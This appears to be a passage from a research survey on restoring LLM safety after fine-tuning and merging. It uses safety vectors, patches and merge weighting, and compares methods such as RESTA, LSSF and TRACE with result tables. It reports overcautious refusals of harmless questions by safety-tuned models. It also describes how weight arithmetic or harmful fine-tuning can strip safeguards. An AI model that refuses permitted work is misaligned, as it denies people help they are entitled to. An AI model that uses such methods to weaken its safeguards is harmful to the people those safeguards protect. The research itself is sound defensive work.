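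Zhou and colleagues compared the filtered vector with RESTA on three tasks: sorting news stories by topic, sorting questions by topic, and answering medical questions. They used LoRA for the first two and full fine-tuning for the third. Task scores are accuracy for the sorting tasks and overlap with reference answers for the medical task. The refusal columns show the share of CATQA questions the model refused, as judged by Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier from Meta.

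| Model and task | Task, no repair | Task, RESTA | Task, LSSF | Refusals, no repair | Refusals, RESTA | Refusals, LSSF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, news | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 19% | 92% | 93% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, questions | 0.68 | 0.63 | 0.68 | 12% | 81% | 99% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, medicine | 0.52 | 0.43 | 0.50 | 15% | 95% | 95% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, news | 0.86 | 0.69 | 0.85 | 12% | 72% | 100% |
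| Llama-3.1-8B, questions | 0.63 | 0.25 | 0.64 | 12% | 62% | 99% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, medicine | 0.53 | 0.27 | 0.50 | 12% | 97% | 99% |

RESTA and LSSF are nearly equal for Qwen on news, but RESTA badly damages the Llama models. With LSSF, task scores stay within 0.03 of the unrepaired model's score in every case.

In another experiment, Zhou and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to resist attempts to get around its safeguards, then compared the full weight change with the part that the filter kept. With the full change, safety on AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, rose from 87% to 98%, but the model's score on a reasoning benchmark fell from 68 to 20 and its instruction-following score from 82 to 35. Adding only the filtered part to the original model also gave 98% safety, with scores of 69 for reasoning and 82 for instruction following. Most of the damage therefore came from the part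 that the filter discarded.

These tests don't show how often the repaired models refuse harmless questions that sound dangerous. The models kept their benchmark scores, so they aren't refusing everything, but the benchmarks consist of ordinary reasoning problems, few of which sound dangerous.

### How the repairs compare

Some repairs don't require an unsafe copy of the model. *Safeguard Fine-Tuned LLMs Through Pre- and Post-Tuning Model Merging* (2025) merges a model's weights from before and after fine-tuning, which reduces the loss of safety without extra safety data. *SafeMERGE* merges safe layers into the fine-tuned model only where its layers have moved away from safe behaviour. *Combining Domain and Alignment Vectors to Achieve Better Knowledge-Safety Trade-offs in LLMs* interpolates between a vector for medical or financial knowledge and an alignment vector, and reports large safety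 gains with little or no loss on tests of that knowledge.

Harder tests show the weakness of a fixed vector. *TRACE* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) considers a company that fine-tunes models on data its customers upload, some of which may be harmful. The method trains one low-rank patch per base model in advance. It alternates between simulating a fine-tuning run that weakens safety and training the patch to restore the weakened model's refusals without harming ordinary tasks. The patch is therefore trained on many degrees of damage, whereas RESTA's vector comes from a single unsafe copy.

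The tested models were fine-tuned on a mixture of task data and harmful examples. SafeDelta, in the fourth column, suppresses the parts of a customer's fine-tuning update that affect safety.

| Model and task | Safe answers, no repair | RESTA | SafeDelta | TRACE | Task accuracy, no repair | Task accuracy, TRACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, summaries | 11% | 13% | 98% | 100% | 47% | 47% |
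| Llama-3.1-8B, database queries | 20% | 21% | 98% | 98% | 76% | 77% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, mathematics | 12% | 21% | 98% | 100% | 40% | 40% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, summaries | 2% | 30% | 100% | 98% | 50% | 50% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, database queries | 4% | 4% | 100% | 94% | 77% | 78% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, mathematics | 1% | 50% | 100% | 100% | 59% | 57% |

SafeDelta is as good as TRACE here, but TRACE does better when customers upload only harmful examples. In all six such tests, TRACE brought the share of safe answers back to 100%, while SafeDelta reached between 12% and 44%. RESTA reached 99% in the mildest Llama test but only 15% and 8% in the other two. That fits the formula above, since a λ large enough for one fine-tuning run can be far too small for another.

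Seth and colleagues compared a plain safety vector with two methods that need further training. Safety-constrained retraining repeats the fine-tuning while protecting refusals, and unlearning trains the finished model against harmful content. The table shows the average refusal rate across their seven benchmarks.

| Model and fine-tuning data | No repair | Safety vector | Retraining | Unlearning |
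|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, mathematics | 78% | 97% | 94% | 94% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, law | 52% | 73% | 94% | 83% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, programming | 51% | 71% | 95% | 99% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, programming | 14% | 68% | 89% | 99% |

Adding the vector takes seconds and works well after mild damage. After severe damage, the slower methods do better, but retraining takes hours and requires the original task data. Retraining also raised task accuracy compared with the unrepaired models, by 9 points in mathematics and 10 in law. Another quick repair, SCRUB, reduced mathematics accuracy to zero, which would not have been visible from a safety benchmark alone.

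The 97% in the first row is also higher than the original Llama model's 80%. Seth and colleagues caution that a high refusal rate doesn't prove a model is safe, because the average doesn't distinguish appropriate refusals from indiscriminate ones.

Researchers disagree about whether one vector can suit all fine-tuned models. LSSF relies on the assumption that safety occupies a few stable directions, separate from general ability. In *You Snooze, You Lose*, Arazzi, Kembu and colleagues (2026) tested a similar assumption by training pairs of adapters that differed only in whether their training data included safety examples. The weight change that made a medical adapter safe was almost perpendicular to the one that made a legal adapter safe. Instead of using one vector, the team trained a network to calculate a separate correction for each adapter. On average across eight fields, these corrections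 cut the success rate of harmful prompts from about 70% to 13% and kept 88% of the adapters' specialist knowledge.

Both findings could be right, because the studies started from different kinds of model. Zhou and colleagues repaired models that had already learned to refuse, so the vector only had to strengthen an existing mechanism. Arazzi and colleagues used pretrained models that did not refuse, so the adapter had to supply the whole behaviour. A single safety vector is therefore more likely to work for a fine-tuned chat model than for an adapter built on one that has only been pretrained.

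### Faults that spread through merging

Merging models can also remove safety by accident. Hammoud and colleagues (2024) found in *Model Merging and Safety Alignment* that common merging methods pass on a model's misalignment along with its expertise. For example, averaging weights can weaken a safety vector. If two of three models contain the vector at full strength and the third lacks it, the average contains it at two-thirds strength. If training pushed the third model equally far in the opposite direction, the average contains it at only one-third strength.

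To fix this, they treat safety as a skill that the merged model has to keep. They generate harmful questions with safe answers, add examples from each model's specialist field, and choose the merging weights that perform well on both. A poorly aligned expert can then receive less weight.

The faults may be hard to spot. *AlignMerge* (2025) describes merged models whose answers stay below a toxicity classifier's cutoff even though other measurements show them drifting away from the safest of the original models. Its method limits this drift during the merge, and the merged models in its examples don't share the safest model's habit of refusing to discuss any protest or security training. Engineers should therefore test each model for safety before merging, then test the merged model.

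### Scaling safety up and down

Shahriar and colleagues tested safety as a continuous setting. They made a safety vector for Mistral-7B from PKU-SafeRLHF pairs in which the preferred answer was safe and the rejected one unsafe. On test pairs, the base model gave the safe answer the higher likelihood 53% of the time, barely better than chance. With the vector added at λ = 1, this rose to 93%.

Subtracting the safety vector gave inconsistent results and never made the model reliably prefer unsafe answers. Shahriar and colleagues point out that the safety dataset, unlike their expertise data, has no graded levels. This might explain uneven changes between the extremes, but not why subtraction failed to reverse the preference. Because of what the test measures, the result is also not evidence that subtracting a safety vector is harmless.

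Preference accuracy measures likelihoods, not what the model would write, and averaging over tokens gives little weight to the start of an answer. The first 5 tokens of a 200-token answer may decide whether the model refuses, but they make up only 2.5% of the average. The test therefore doesn't show how often the model complies with harmful requests, whether it withstands deliberate attacks, or how many harmless questions it refuses. Measuring these requires having the model generate text, as in the RESTA and LSSF experiments.

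To check whether adjusting expertise also affects safety, Shahriar and colleagues added the medical vector to a version of the model that already had safety training. As λ went from −1 to 1, the share of medical questions on which the model gave the expert answer the highest probability rose by 0.81, while the safety score varied by 0.11. The vector therefore still worked on a later version of the model, so a new one doesn't have to be trained after each update.

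The change in safety is much smaller than the change in expertise, but it may still matter. If the score fell from 0.93 to 0.82, the share of pairs in which the unsafe answer ranks higher would rise from 7% to 18%. Shahriar and colleagues claim no loss of safety only for strengths from −1 to 0.7, which suggests that the loss occurs above 0.7. A provider could use a result like this to set an upper limit on expertise.

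### Who should control the setting

One argument for user control is that safety training can make a model decline harmless questions, as the PPO vectors of Liang and colleagues did. Another is that people disagree about what counts as harm. CATQA's categories come from the usage policies of OpenAI and Meta, and include adult content, political campaigning and tailored financial advice. One of its "harmful" questions asks how to use tax loopholes to pay less tax on retirement income. Shahriar and colleagues, by contrast, treat a specific answer to a personal finance question as the desired expert behaviour in their data. They argue that a healthcare provider may need detailed medical answers while a public health forum may prefer general ones. Song and Zheng likewise present averaging preference models as a way for individuals to adapt a model to their own values.

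Whether lowering λ helps depends on how well the vector separates dangerous requests from harmless ones. If it only makes the model more likely to refuse any request, lowering λ will reduce refusals of both kinds. *Towards Comprehensive Post Safety Alignment of Large Language Models via Safety Patching* (2024) found that existing merging methods did not resolve this conflict between refusing dangerous requests and answering harmless ones.

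A more selective edit might. Chhabra and colleagues' full method changes a layer's output h to

h + α(r · Πh)r

where r is the refusal direction, Π keeps only the part of h that lies in directions active on harmful prompts, and α is the strength. The edit is therefore large for inputs that resemble harmful ones and close to zero for others. They report a negligible change in needless refusals. If that holds up, users could get fewer needless refusals without lowering safeguards at all.

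The main argument against user control is that people can use the same arithmetic to remove safety as well as add it, as Song and Zheng warn. Shahriar and colleagues add that someone could build a vector specifically to produce harmful or deceptive answers. They also say it becomes unclear who is responsible for what a model writes if a user moves it outside the limits its developers intended.

*Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) argues that the added risk is small for open models. It reports tests of two instruction-tuned models merged with their base models at strengths from 0.1 to 0.9. Safety scores on a test of toxic text fell towards the base models' level as the share of base weights grew, but scores on a test of hazardous knowledge hardly changed. The paper argues that a merged model adds no new risk because the base models are already public, and that such a model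 is "inherently at least as safe as the base model".

The first half of that argument is stronger than the second. Anyone who holds the weights can usually fine-tune them too, so vectors make it easier to lower safeguards but are not usually needed to do it. A merged model could still be less safe than its base, because behaviour may not change steadily between the two models being merged. It may also follow instructions much better than the base, which would make any harmful answers more useful. The argument applies only to interpolation with a public base model, not to negative strengths or models whose weights are private.

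### Setting limits

A provider that hosts the model can enforce limits because users have no access to the weights. *TRACE* assumes this arrangement, in which customers send text to the fine-tuned model and the company keeps both the weights and the patch. The provider can let users choose λ within a fixed range. It can also hold the safety vector at one strength while users adjust tone or expertise. A developer that publishes the weights can't enforce any of these limits.

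Testing only the ends of a permitted range can miss problems, because a strength in the middle may behave worse than either end, and vectors that are safe separately may interfere. A short list of settings is therefore more practical to test than a continuous control. A setting that gives no harmful answers in 300 independent tests probably has a true rate below 1% on similar prompts. At 300 tests each, the 9,261 settings that Shahriar and colleagues searched would need about 2.8 million test answers. Allowing only three strengths per vector would reduce this to 27 settings and 8,100 answers.

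The tests also have to match the model's use. Seth and colleagues describe an assistant for credit decisions that they fine-tuned on 1,035 loan cases. Fine-tuning lowered its refusal rate on generally harmful requests only from 91.5% to 87.5%. But on prompts designed to provoke unfair lending, the share of answers that justified a decision by traits such as sex or religion rose from 67% to 96%. After repair, the model refused 93.5% of generally harmful requests, more than the original, so a company that relied on that benchmark would have approved it, even though 92% of its lending answers were still biased. Judging by the percentages, there were probably only 24 lending prompts, so the drop from 96% to 92% may be a single answer.

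Seth and colleagues' software releases a repaired model only after it passes set safety thresholds, and stores each version so that engineers can return to an earlier one. A provider that offers adjustable settings could apply the same check to each one. Recording the setting used for each answer would also help with accountability, because an investigator could tell whether a harmful answer came from a setting the provider had approved.
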